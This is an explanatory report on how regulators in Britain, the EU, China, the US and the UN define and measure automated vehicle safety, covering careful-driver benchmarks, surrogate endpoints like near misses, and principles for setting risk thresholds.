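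The highest standard has no agreed definition. When the British government asked for evidence in 2025, suggestions included making vehicles ten times safer than human drivers. Other responses compared cars with trains and aircraft, where the public tolerates much less risk. The department's summary of the 80 responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), records the objection that a higher standard would be unrealistic or impossible to measure. The measurement objection is weak, since anyone who can measure a careful driver's crash rate can also set the limit at half that rate. If nobody can measure that rate, the careful driver standard has the same problem.

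The stronger objection to a higher standard is that it delays deployment. Suppose a fleet as safe as the careful drivers in the example could replace 100 million miles a year of average driving now, and a fleet twice as safe could do so in three years. Waiting would mean 300 more injury crashes. The better fleet would then prevent 50 more crashes a year than the first, so it would take six years to offset the delay, and longer if the first fleet would have improved anyway.

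The Law Commissions found that everyone they consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but found no agreement beyond that. They recommended requiring ministers to publish a standard. In 2022 the government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

### What current rules ask for

The UN rules of June 2026 consist of UN Regulation No. 185, which is still pending, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries without mutual recognition of approvals can write into their own law. Both use a competent and careful driver as the benchmark, though Regulation No. 185 does so only "as a general concept". Both leave the proof that a vehicle matches this driver to the safety case.

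UN working groups have been drafting guidance on what this means. Britain proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A related proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers compare their system with a reference driver, for example by using crash data from a suitable group of drivers, show that it behaves as a careful driver would, or combine the two methods. The proposal does not rank the methods, so two manufacturers could pick different reference drivers and both comply, much as two medical device makers can set different risk criteria under ISO 14971. The first UN workshop on applying both regulations took place on 15 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs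 (2026).

The EU's comparison with manually driven vehicles seems closer to the average driver than to the careful one, because some of those vehicles have drunk or distracted drivers. The 2022 regulation also gives an indicative fatality rate, but manufacturers do not have to adopt it.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where nobody needs to be ready while the system is within its ODD. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have safety procedures throughout the product's life and test in simulation, on test sites and on roads. The article mentions neither a reference driver nor an overall safety figure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's representative told a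 UN meeting in January that the national rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions.

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so no federal official has to decide beforehand whether an ADS drives as well as a careful person. The later test for defects does not use a reference driver either. At the January meeting, the American representative said her government intended to publish the draft global regulation for public comment. If the United States adopts it, federal law would include a reference driver but no numerical threshold.

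### Britain's ten principles

Britain is now defining what a careful and competent driver does. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. The Act requires the transport secretary to publish principles for judging safety. These must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer with these vehicles than without them.

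The Department for Transport published its draft on 17 June 2026. The Act speaks of safety "equivalent to, or higher than" the careful driver's, and the department chose "equivalent". Its ten principles, in brief, are that self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
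5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

An observer could judge most of these by watching the vehicle drive. Robotaxis that got in the way of San Francisco's fire crews would fail the eighth, although their interference did not show up in an injury rate. The sixth, improving road safety, is an outcome that nobody can see from the passenger seat. Assessors will need crash data, broken down by type of road user, to tell whether a fleet achieves it.

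The tenth principle comes closest to defining the careful driver. Under it, any comparison with human drivers should use unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers in comparable places and circumstances. This in effect describes how to select a benchmark population, although the department sets no benchmark.

The recipe would be hard to follow. In the example of 100 drivers, an analyst might remove all 110 crashes of the ten bad drivers but, having no record of how far those people drove, leave their ten million miles in the total. The careful driver's rate would then be 0.9 per million miles instead of 1. If police recorded drinking or phone use in only half of those crashes, the analyst would remove only 55, and the rate would be 1.45. A fleet with 1.2 crashes per million miles would fail against the first rate and pass against the second, so the result would depend on how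 completely police recorded the causes of crashes.

### Why the draft has no numerical target

Some people had asked the department to set a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of them. The department declined, mainly because it could not establish whether a vehicle met such a target before authorising it. Britain has no large driverless fleets, and its pilots will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Collision figures are also available only after the vehicles have been on the road.

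The example supports the department on this point. Fifty cars that each drive 30,000 miles a year would cover 1.5 million miles. Over many such years, a fleet no safer than the average driver would average three injury crashes a year, and the careful fleet would average 1.5. But in about one year in five the first fleet would have one or none, and in about one year in five the careful fleet would have three or more. A one-year pilot could therefore easily rank the two fleets in the wrong order.

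The department also questions the human baseline. Safety varies between types of road, local data are sparse, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. The department does not expect these problems to affect national trends much, but they make local comparisons unreliable, and an ADS usually operates in a particular area.

None of this shows that a numerical target would be wrong in principle. The Act already requires the transport secretary to assess every year how the self-driving fleet performs, including how well it matches the principles. The department could set a target for that assessment now and apply it once the fleet has driven enough miles. It is willing to rely on outcomes where they exist, since it cites crash results from Waymo, the American robotaxi company, as evidence that current vehicles do better than the average driver.

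### What the public understood by "careful and competent"

The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops, which DG Cities and Reed Mobility describe in its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Eighty-four people took part in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. They discussed road safety, questioned an expert, sorted scenarios, and ranked the kinds of evidence they would trust.

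Most participants thought the standard was reasonable but vaguely worded. One driver in Stirling complained that people in the room had 15 different opinions about what it meant. Participants also disagreed about how many drivers already meet the standard. Most drivers in the workshops thought that most British drivers do, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed. Some participants wanted automated vehicles to drive better than the top 5% of drivers.

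Support grew once the facilitators presented the careful driver as a "golden standard" well above the average. The researchers recommend that the official criteria equate the standard with the very best drivers. The department promises only that a careful and competent driver is better than average, which is true of the 90 careful drivers among the 100 in the example. Participants may therefore have endorsed a stricter standard than the one in the draft.

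Workshop participants tended to describe careful driving through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards or leaving space for cyclists, and the department cites this in favour of its approach. But when participants discussed how a company should prove its vehicle safe, they put most trust in independent certification and real-world safety outcomes, and they distrusted information directly from manufacturers. The researchers concluded that the rules may need measures of both behaviour and outcomes. The workshops support relying on behaviour more clearly for describing good driving than for proving that a vehicle achieves it.

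### Examiners as judges

Driving examiners already judge careful driving without counting crashes. British examiners follow the *Guide to assessment and marking* from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the country's driving tests. They compare the driving they observe with a set of competencies, paying attention to safety decisions and vehicle control. The DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle types, have adapted this framework for automated vehicles.

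It will first support applications for commercial pilots without a safety driver, and the department expects it to support full authorisation later. The Department for Transport's guidance for those pilots, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), already requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Officials check this by reviewing the company's safety case, and an examiner's assessment gives them evidence from outside the company.

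The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar assessment for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for examiners at the CBR, the Dutch driving test organisation. This standard is much more specific than the British one. RDW could have such people drive the same route as the vehicle and compare their speeds, gaps and reactions with the system's. But there are probably too few of them to yield a useful crash rate, so the Dutch definition is better suited to assessing behaviour than outcomes.

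### From careful behaviour to fewer crashes

Britain's Department for Transport considers that if automated vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers, and road safety will improve. The British approach relies on this view, but the department does not test it.

People who have met the same behavioural standard can evidently have quite different crash rates. All new drivers have passed the driving test, yet respondents to the 2025 call for evidence pointed out that 20% of collisions involve a driver aged 17 to 24, and that an earlier departmental study, Cohort II, found that new drivers became significantly safer in the months after passing.

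Part of the explanation may be that people drive better in front of an examiner than when they are alone and distracted by a phone. An ADS has an advantage here because it runs the same software after the test as during it and never gets tired or drunk. The department notes that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Britain in 2020. Automation might not prevent all of these collisions, because an ADS can also make errors and other road users will still make mistakes.

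But examiners can infer less from watching a machine drive than from watching a person, because human skills carry over between situations. Someone who handles a busy roundabout well in the rain can probably handle a quieter one at dusk. Software may drive smoothly for weeks and then fail to recognise a wheelchair user or a child in an unusual costume. A software fault can also affect a whole fleet, and respondents to the call for evidence warned that automated vehicles vary less than people do and so might be consistently wrong in certain situations.

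Rare situations are the hardest to observe. If a child runs out between parked cars once in 10,000 miles, an examiner who watched 100 drives of 20 miles each would have an 18% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, the vehicle would probably stop in time, and the examiner would learn little about whether it hits one such child in 500 or one in 1,000. Testers can stage a rare situation many times on a track or in simulation, but only if they have thought of it.

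Even a fleet that drives exactly like careful people might not make the roads safer. In the example, it would have half as many crashes per mile as average drivers, but total injuries would rise if cheap rides and empty trips between passengers more than doubled the distance driven. The fleet would then achieve the Act's first aim but not its second. One respondent also feared that an overly cautious vehicle would frustrate other drivers, and the department records a concern that they might drive more aggressively around it.

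A vehicle could also be very safe without driving like a careful person. It might see in every direction at once, react sooner, and leave gaps that would look odd to an examiner. Marking it down for unfamiliar behaviour could make it less safe. The department recognises that automated driving may look and feel different, but under the fifth principle other road users should still be able to understand it.

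### The case for behaviours and the case for numbers

The best argument for a behavioural standard is that officials can assess a vehicle's behaviour before anyone gets hurt. After a single crash, the standard also helps an investigator judge whether the vehicle should have slowed down, which a fleet's injury rate cannot show. It also covers bad driving that happens to injure no one, such as passing a cyclist much too closely.

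techUK, a trade association for technology companies, argues that no single metric will work for all automated vehicles in all ODDs, and that data on human driving seldom match a particular ODD. This is a good reason not to set one national figure, but a weaker reason not to set a separate figure for each ODD. Local data may, however, be too poor to set those separate figures yet.

The best argument for judging safety by numbers is that people outside the company and the ministry can check them. Two examiners may disagree about whether a vehicle responded to a hazard "proactively", and an official under pressure to approve a popular service could accept the more favourable opinion. An injury rate also reflects faults that nobody thought to test for. But a fleet must drive far enough to produce such numbers, so behavioural criteria seem most useful before then and numbers afterwards. The Act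 allows both, since it separates authorisation from annual monitoring.

Behavioural standards can also include numbers. Some respondents to the call for evidence suggested that an ADS should react in less than 1.6 seconds, the time they said courts consider reasonable for a human driver. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 21 metres in that time. Others proposed a model based on speed, space, surprise and consequence, which would make "careful and competent" measurable. Such limits would make the examiners' judgements easier to check, though a link to injuries would still need to be proven.

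In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, which represents transport technology organisations, similarly supports the draft principles but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have published a response by early December. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, and the department expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

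## Choosing what to measure, and when an early measure can stand in for injuries

Once a regulator has chosen a reference driver, someone still has to decide which outcome to compare. Deaths matter most but are very rare. Less severe outcomes provide more data but are less relevant, down to near misses, which happen every day and hurt nobody.

### From deaths to near misses

The frequencies in the table below are rough and come from different countries. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, estimate that Britain has 1.7 fatal vehicle crashes per 10 million hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about one fatal crash every 180 million miles. For every death, British police record roughly 17 serious injuries and about 80 injuries of any severity.

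*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study of roads in California and Virginia, provides the table's figures for police-reported crashes and hard braking. The figures for contacts come from Waymo's crash reports to the US road safety regulator. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 of these reports in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, or about 5 to 6 per million miles.

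| Endpoint | How often it occurs | How reliably people record it | How close it is to the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | One fatal crash in about 180 million miles | Almost always | The worst harm, but ignores everyone who survives |
| Serious injury | About 17 for every death | Well, though police and hospitals may grade severity differently | Very close |
| Any injury | About 80 for every death | Poorly when the injury is minor | Close, but a bruise counts as much as a broken spine |
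| Airbag deployment | Less often than police-reported crashes | Very well, because the car's electronics log it | Shows a violent impact, but usually misses pedestrians and cyclists |
| Police-reported crash | 2 to 8 per million miles | Depends on the police force and on whether anyone calls it | Moderate, since many crashes only damage metal |
| Any contact | At least 5 to 6 per million miles for Waymo | Well by a robotaxi's sensors, badly by human drivers | Loose |
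| Traffic violation | On many ordinary trips, if slight speeding counts | For human drivers, only when police or a camera catch it | Loose, since most violations harm nobody and a few kill |
| Near miss | 2,000 to 30,000 hard-braking events per million miles | Well, once someone has fixed a threshold | Furthest away |

The rows for crashes and contacts use different definitions, so they don't show whether Waymo crashes more or less often than people do.

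A comparison with human drivers only works if the endpoint is recorded the same way for both. Counting every contact is useful for tracking one fleet over time but nearly useless for comparing it with human drivers, who rarely report a scraped bumper. Airbag deployment allows a much fairer comparison, because human-driven cars log it too. But a car that hits a pedestrian at 20 miles an hour may not deploy an airbag, so a fleet could improve on this endpoint while injuring more pedestrians.

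Safety engineers call crashes and injuries lagging measures because they are available only after harm occurs. Leading measures, such as hard braking or short following distances, describe driving that may come before harm. The difficulty with leading measures is relating the behaviour to the likelihood of a crash (Souman, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2021). That likelihood also depends on how other road users respond.

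Developers want leading measures because they track events that happen often. On Californian local roads, hard braking was about 4,000 times as common as police-reported crashes. In a million miles, a fleet might have a handful of crashes but thousands of hard stops, enough to compare two software versions before a newer one replaces them. Developers can also learn from near misses without anyone being injured. These measures become surrogate endpoints when developers use them in place of injuries. The same is true of counts of safety drivers' takeovers and scores on driving benchmarks.

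### How medicine tests a surrogate

Between 20% and 78% of clinical trials use a surrogate as their primary endpoint, depending on the disease and the definition, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024). For example, trials may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour shrinkage instead of survival.

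Using a surrogate in place of the true outcome requires two kinds of evidence. First, the surrogate must predict the outcome, as high blood pressure predicts strokes. Second, a treatment's effect on the surrogate must predict its effect on the outcome, as when drugs that lower blood pressure more also prevent more strokes. People often prove only the first. Yellow-stained fingers predict lung cancer quite well, but cleaning them doesn't prevent it, because smoking causes both.

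The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the classic test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measure deserves the name "surrogate" only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers often break this down into four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies to multiple sclerosis:

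1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome go together.
4. Once the analyst knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction of the true outcome.

The fourth condition, that the whole effect of the treatment shows up in the surrogate, is by far the hardest to meet. For driving, it would mean that an analyst who knew a vehicle's near-miss record could predict its injuries just as well without knowing whether a person or a computer had been driving.

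Meeting all four conditions doesn't prove that the surrogate is sound. A small trial can seem to satisfy the fourth because it has too few patients to detect a remaining effect. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* also notes that something else may cause both the surrogate and the outcome. This can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment still does harm.

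Statisticians therefore prefer to compare many trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome. They plot each trial's effect on one against its effect on the other and check how closely the points follow a line. They can then use the line to find the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would predict a real benefit. Few surrogates predict the true outcome well. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which 52% of the surrogates had only a weak correlation with overall survival (0.7 or less), and 23% had a strong one (0.85 or more). A surrogate that is valid in one setting may not be valid for another drug, or even for another stage of the same cancer.

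### CAST: the drugs that corrected the heartbeat

Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many premature beats. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect that the drugs would save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, which planned to randomise 4,400 patients, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

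Patients were eligible if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six premature heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Before randomisation, doctors openly gave them one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) and used a portable heart recorder to check whether the drugs suppressed the premature beats. By March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase. The drugs suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients entered the randomised trial, in which neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking a drug and who was taking a placebo.

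After an average of ten months, *Preliminary report* (1989) gave these results for encainide and flecainide:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia or nonfatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

This is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). The investigators could not explain how the drugs had killed people. They continued testing moricizine in a second trial, which also ended early, in 1991, because of excess deaths.

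The trial enrolled only patients whose premature heartbeats the drugs had suppressed, so the surrogate looked excellent in every participant. Premature beats did predict death, but suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely. A doctor in ordinary practice would hardly have noticed the harm, since some heart attack survivors die anyway and the recordings looked better. Detecting it required counting deaths and comparing them with those in a control group.

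Surrogate endpoints have also failed in cases other than CAST. Manyara and colleagues describe rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug approved for lowering blood glucose and later linked to heart attacks and heart failure, the kind of harm the FDA's 2008 limits were meant to catch. In another trial, venetoclax delayed the progression of a blood cancer but increased deaths, which the researchers discovered because they had recorded survival as a secondary endpoint. But evidence against a surrogate, like evidence for it, comes from a particular setting. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result to patients with quite different heart conditions.

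### Measuring a near miss

The two most familiar near-miss measures are times. Time to collision (TTC) is how long it would take two road users to collide if both kept their present speed and course. For a car behind another in the same lane,

*TTC = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car ahead)*

TTC exists only while the car behind is faster. Post-encroachment time (PET) suits crossing paths. It is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it:

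*PET = time the second road user arrives − time the first one leaves*

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 9 metres behind another car travelling at 10. The following car's TTC is 9 / (15 − 10) = 1.8 seconds. It then turns into a side street. A pedestrian steps out of its path at 12.0 seconds and the car reaches the same spot at 12.9 seconds, so the PET is 0.9 seconds. TTC is a prediction that usually doesn't come true, because someone brakes, while PET describes what happened.

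Whether 1.8 seconds counts as a near miss depends on the threshold. *Can Safe Driving Patterns Be Identified?* (Tselentis, Papadimitriou and Tejada, 2026) cites 2 seconds as the limit for a critical conflict but uses 1.6 in its own analysis. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, uses 1.0 second for a near miss and 0.5 for an unsafe event. The car also needs only mild braking. With a closing speed of 5 metres per second and a gap of 9 metres, it must slow by 5² / (2 × 9), or about 1.4 m/s², to match the speed of the car ahead before reaching it. That is well under the 3.35 m/s² limit that Tselentis and colleagues use for risky braking.

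TTC also misses some obviously dangerous driving. A car following three metres behind another at 70 miles an hour has no TTC as long as both cars keep the same speed.

### How well near misses predict crashes

In one of the largest tests so far, Li and colleagues compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the researchers adjusted for road type, ramps and number of lanes. One motorway merge in California with more than 80 crashes in ten years had over 70 times the average rate of hard braking for the state's motorways.

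The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, as such models usually do, a road with twice as much hard braking has about 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. A conversion from hard braking to crashes based on Virginia data would be badly wrong in California.

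The braking data also came from a recent month and the crash data from the preceding years, so the link can reflect only things that change slowly, such as a junction's layout. The link helps a highway engineer decide which junction to rebuild, but it isn't evidence that a vehicle will crash less often if it brakes hard less often. The same limit applies to a study described in *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026), which found a strong correlation between hard braking and rear-end crashes at just eight intersections.

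A developer could easily repeat the mistake behind CAST. Hard braking predicts crashes, so engineers might tune the software to brake more gently. The number of hard stops would fall on every road, but some of those stops had been preventing collisions.

Counting near misses below a threshold doesn't produce a crash rate either. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a remedy from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes. Analysts fit a curve to the most severe near misses and extend it to the point of collision, where TTC is zero. One study did this with data from automated vehicles' sensors in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. If *m* is the typical shortest TTC in an hour at some junction, *σ* measures how much that value varies, and *ξ* describes how slowly the extremes thin out, a common form of the curve gives

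*chance of a crash in an hour = 1 − exp(−(1 + ξm/σ)^(−1/ξ))*

At a hypothetical junction where *m* is 2 seconds and *σ* is 0.25, the formula predicts a crash about once in 360 hours if *ξ* is 0.1, but about once in 10 million hours if *ξ* is −0.1. Both values may fit a dataset without crashes reasonably well, so these estimates need checking against real crashes before anyone relies on them.

### Whether the link holds for a machine

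Nearly all this evidence comes from human drivers. According to earlier research cited by Li and colleagues, near misses can serve as a surrogate for crashes if the two have similar causes and their frequencies are strongly correlated. Either condition might not hold for an ADS.

How dangerous a given TTC is depends on how quickly the driver or ADS reacts. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 20 metres from a stopped vehicle, so its TTC is 2 seconds. A driver who takes 1.6 seconds to react has 4 metres left in which to brake. Even at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 6.6 metres per second. An ADS that reacts in 0.4 seconds and brakes equally hard stops with almost 9 metres to spare. A TTC threshold taken from human driving would therefore make this ADS look more dangerous than it is.

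The opposite error, in which an ADS has few near misses but still crashes, is worse. Looking at a phone causes both near misses and crashes among human drivers, but an ADS might keep generous gaps to everything it detects and then drive into something it doesn't detect. If analysts calculate TTC from the vehicle's own sensor data, a near miss with an undetected pedestrian won't appear in the log, however close the car came. Independent roadside cameras would help detect these near misses.

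There is some evidence that ADS crashes differ from those of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in ADS operators' reports with a national sample of police-reported crashes, and finds differences that persist however one defines a reportable crash. If so, a formula that converts near misses into injuries for human drivers would give the wrong weight to some kinds of near miss when applied to ADS.

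To validate a surrogate for ADS as medicine does, researchers would treat each software version or fleet as a separate trial and check whether those with fewer near misses also injured fewer people. The 648 Waymo crashes cover three software versions in four cities, so an analyst with matching near-miss counts could plot at most twelve points. That would be a start, but it would link near misses to reportable crashes, not injuries. Until researchers have checked near misses against injuries in this way, a low near-miss count for an ADS is promising but can't replace an injury rate.

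### Scoring a drive by rules

Britain's examiners judge careful driving by watching it. The Dutch research organisation TNO is working with RDW and the driving examiners at CBR to try to turn such judgements into formulas. *Competent Driving Behavior* (Tejada, 2023) describes the method as a set of "assertions" about the relationships between road users. One assertion might be that a car's distance from the vehicle ahead should stay within a certain range for its speed. A driver, human or automated, counts as competent while every applicable relationship stays within its acceptable range.

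Expert assessors provide the ranges. TNO's *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists the other steps as identifying what people in a place expect of drivers, writing those expectations as mathematics, and ranking them, since politeness matters less than avoiding a crash. The result has to be specific to the place. In TNO's *Is it safe for self-driving cars to hit the road yet?* (2024), a TNO researcher remarks that a car programmed for the crowded streets of Lima would not do well in Utrecht.

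Tselentis and colleagues used data from a TNO study in which 15 experienced drivers each drove a stretch of Dutch motorway twice. A CBR assessor in the car pressed a button at least every 30 seconds to rate the driving as competent, neutral or not competent, while instruments recorded speeds and distances 20 times a second. The assessors rated most driving at very short distances as not competent, but they accepted a few close approaches, probably because the situation justified them, and a fixed distance threshold would have failed those drivers.

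The study used only two assessors, analysed only car-following, and included no crashes. It therefore shows how to reproduce an assessor's opinion of motorway driving, but it can't show that drivers within the ranges injure fewer people. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes a related TNO study of following distances as a proof of concept that will need significant expansion to cover the variety of scenarios and driving cultures in Europe.

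Myers and Saigol propose a scoring system for simulated scenarios that combines two kinds of rule. Under *prescriptive* rules, the ADS must never cause a collision if everyone else behaves reasonably, and a single violation fails the whole system. *Risk-based* rules allow, but only rarely, outcomes that even a good driver can't always avoid, such as a crash caused by someone else's recklessness or a brief loss of safety margin. The distinction lets a car break a minor rule to escape a serious crash, as a sensible person would.

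For the risk-based rules, a regulator sets the highest tolerable rate of outcomes of a given severity per hour of driving, *λ*. If a vehicle meets a scenario *e* times an hour, the share of test runs that may end that badly is

*acceptable share = λ / e*

Suppose the regulator tolerates one serious collision per 10 million hours of driving in any one scenario. If a child runs out between parked cars once every 10,000 miles, a car averaging 25 miles an hour encounters this about once every 400 hours, so it may hit at most one such child in 25,000. The car in the earlier example would fail because it hit one in 1,000, which is 25 times the limit.

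Myers and Saigol count outcomes of a given severity *or worse*, so a car about to fail for driving too close can't pass by crashing instead. But each scenario gets the full allowance of these outcomes, so splitting "child runs out" into "child runs out from the left" and "child runs out from the right" doubles the number of children the car is allowed to hit. An overall limit across all scenarios would prevent this.

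Even simulation may not provide enough data on the worst outcomes. Myers and Saigol give the example of a limit of one severe outcome in 10 million runs. Over 10 million runs, a vehicle exactly at that limit would have no severe outcomes 37% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time (the 18% that Myers and Saigol give is the chance of exactly two). Neither zero nor two severe outcomes would therefore prove whether a vehicle meets the limit. Myers and Saigol suggest using less serious outcomes where serious ones are too rare, on the principle that minor and major accidents rise and fall together. That principle treats minor accidents as a surrogate for major ones, and someone would need to test it for each ADS.

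### A procedure for choosing endpoints

A regulator or developer could choose endpoints in the following order, before the fleet starts to drive.

1. **Estimate how many events to expect.** Suppose a fleet will drive 20 million miles in a year, on streets where the reference driver has one injury crash per million. A fleet that merely matched this driver would have about 20 injury crashes, perhaps 4 of them serious, and 0.1 fatal crashes.
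2. **Make the most serious outcome that is common enough the primary endpoint.** Here that is any injury. Serious injury is closer to the value, but with 4 expected, chance alone could easily produce 2 or 7.
3. **Fix the counting rules.** They should state what counts as an injury, who decides, and how long after the crash someone may still report one. The same rules must apply to the human benchmark.
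4. **Record the more serious outcomes anyway.** Deaths and serious injuries become supporting endpoints, with an investigation of every case. The venetoclax trial shows why this matters even when the numbers look too small to be useful.
5. **Add early measures, and say what each may decide.** More hard braking or shorter TTCs can justify an investigation or a pause. Fewer of them shouldn't count as proof of safety until the link to injuries holds for this kind of ADS.
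6. **Add endpoints for harms that injury counts leave out,** such as delays to ambulances and fire crews.

Pedestrians and cyclists need their own endpoints, because total injuries can fall while injuries among them rise. If one injury crash in ten involves a pedestrian or cyclist, the fleet in this example would be expected to have only two such crashes a year. To get more data, the regulator could combine several years or cities. It could also count every contact with a pedestrian or cyclist, even if no one reports an injury, since even a slight knock from a car can hurt an unprotected person.

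Pedestrians and cyclists also need different early measures. PET works for pedestrians at crossings. A car overtaking a cyclist may never have a short TTC, because their paths run side by side, so the useful measures are the sideways gap and the car's passing speed. The two groups should also have separate results where there is enough data, because a car that yields reliably at crossings may still pass cyclists too closely.

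## Setting the threshold and the amount of evidence it needs

After choosing an endpoint, assessors need a value that the fleet must meet and a test of whether it does. ISO 21448 offers methods for both but prescribes no figures. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that although the standard strongly promotes numerical criteria, a manufacturer could comply with its clauses on risk and testing without quantifying any risk.

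### Four ways to justify a threshold

ISO 21448 lists four principles a manufacturer can use to justify a threshold. It also permits other principles, though Betschinske and colleagues know of only one that has been proposed.

*As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) sets two limits on risk. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable, while those below the lower one need no further reduction. Between the limits, the developer must keep reducing the risk as long as the benefit justifies the cost. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) cites a proposal that puts the upper limit near the risk of dying on the road, about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, and the lower limit near the risk of being struck by lightning, about 1 in 10 million per person per year. To set a threshold within this wide range, the developer needs to know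 the cost and expected benefit of each further safety measure.

The *minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM) principle bases the threshold on the death rate at about age ten, when people are least likely to die. Roughly 5 in 100,000 people that age die each year. Because people live with several technical systems at once, a new one may add at most a twentieth of this rate to anyone's risk, or 2.5 deaths per million people a year. Calculating the threshold requires only mortality tables and an estimate of how much time people spend around the system, so the result does not depend on how dangerous driving is today.

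*At least as good as existing systems* is usually known by its French abbreviation, GAMAB. It requires a new system to be no riskier than a comparable system that people already accept, such as an approved robotaxi service or a bus line.

*Positive risk balance* requires automated driving to cause less harm than the human driving it replaces. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition for licensing. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* uses a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle as the comparator. This is stricter than using the average car on the road, because many cars are old. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a national death rate as the baseline. The developer needs loss rates for the operational design domain (ODD) itself, and should check whether the vehicle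 shifts risk onto pedestrians and cyclists.

The results can differ widely. Suppose a regular passenger of a new robotaxi service rides 5,000 miles a year, an older robotaxi service in the same city has 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and human drivers there have 1.09, the American average in 2013.

| Principle | Main data needed | Deaths allowed per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Costs and benefits of further safety measures | Somewhere between 0.002 and 2 |
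| MEM | Mortality tables and exposure | 0.05 |
| GAMAB | Risk of a comparable accepted system | 0.5 |
| Positive risk balance | Human crash rates in the ODD | Less than 1.09 |

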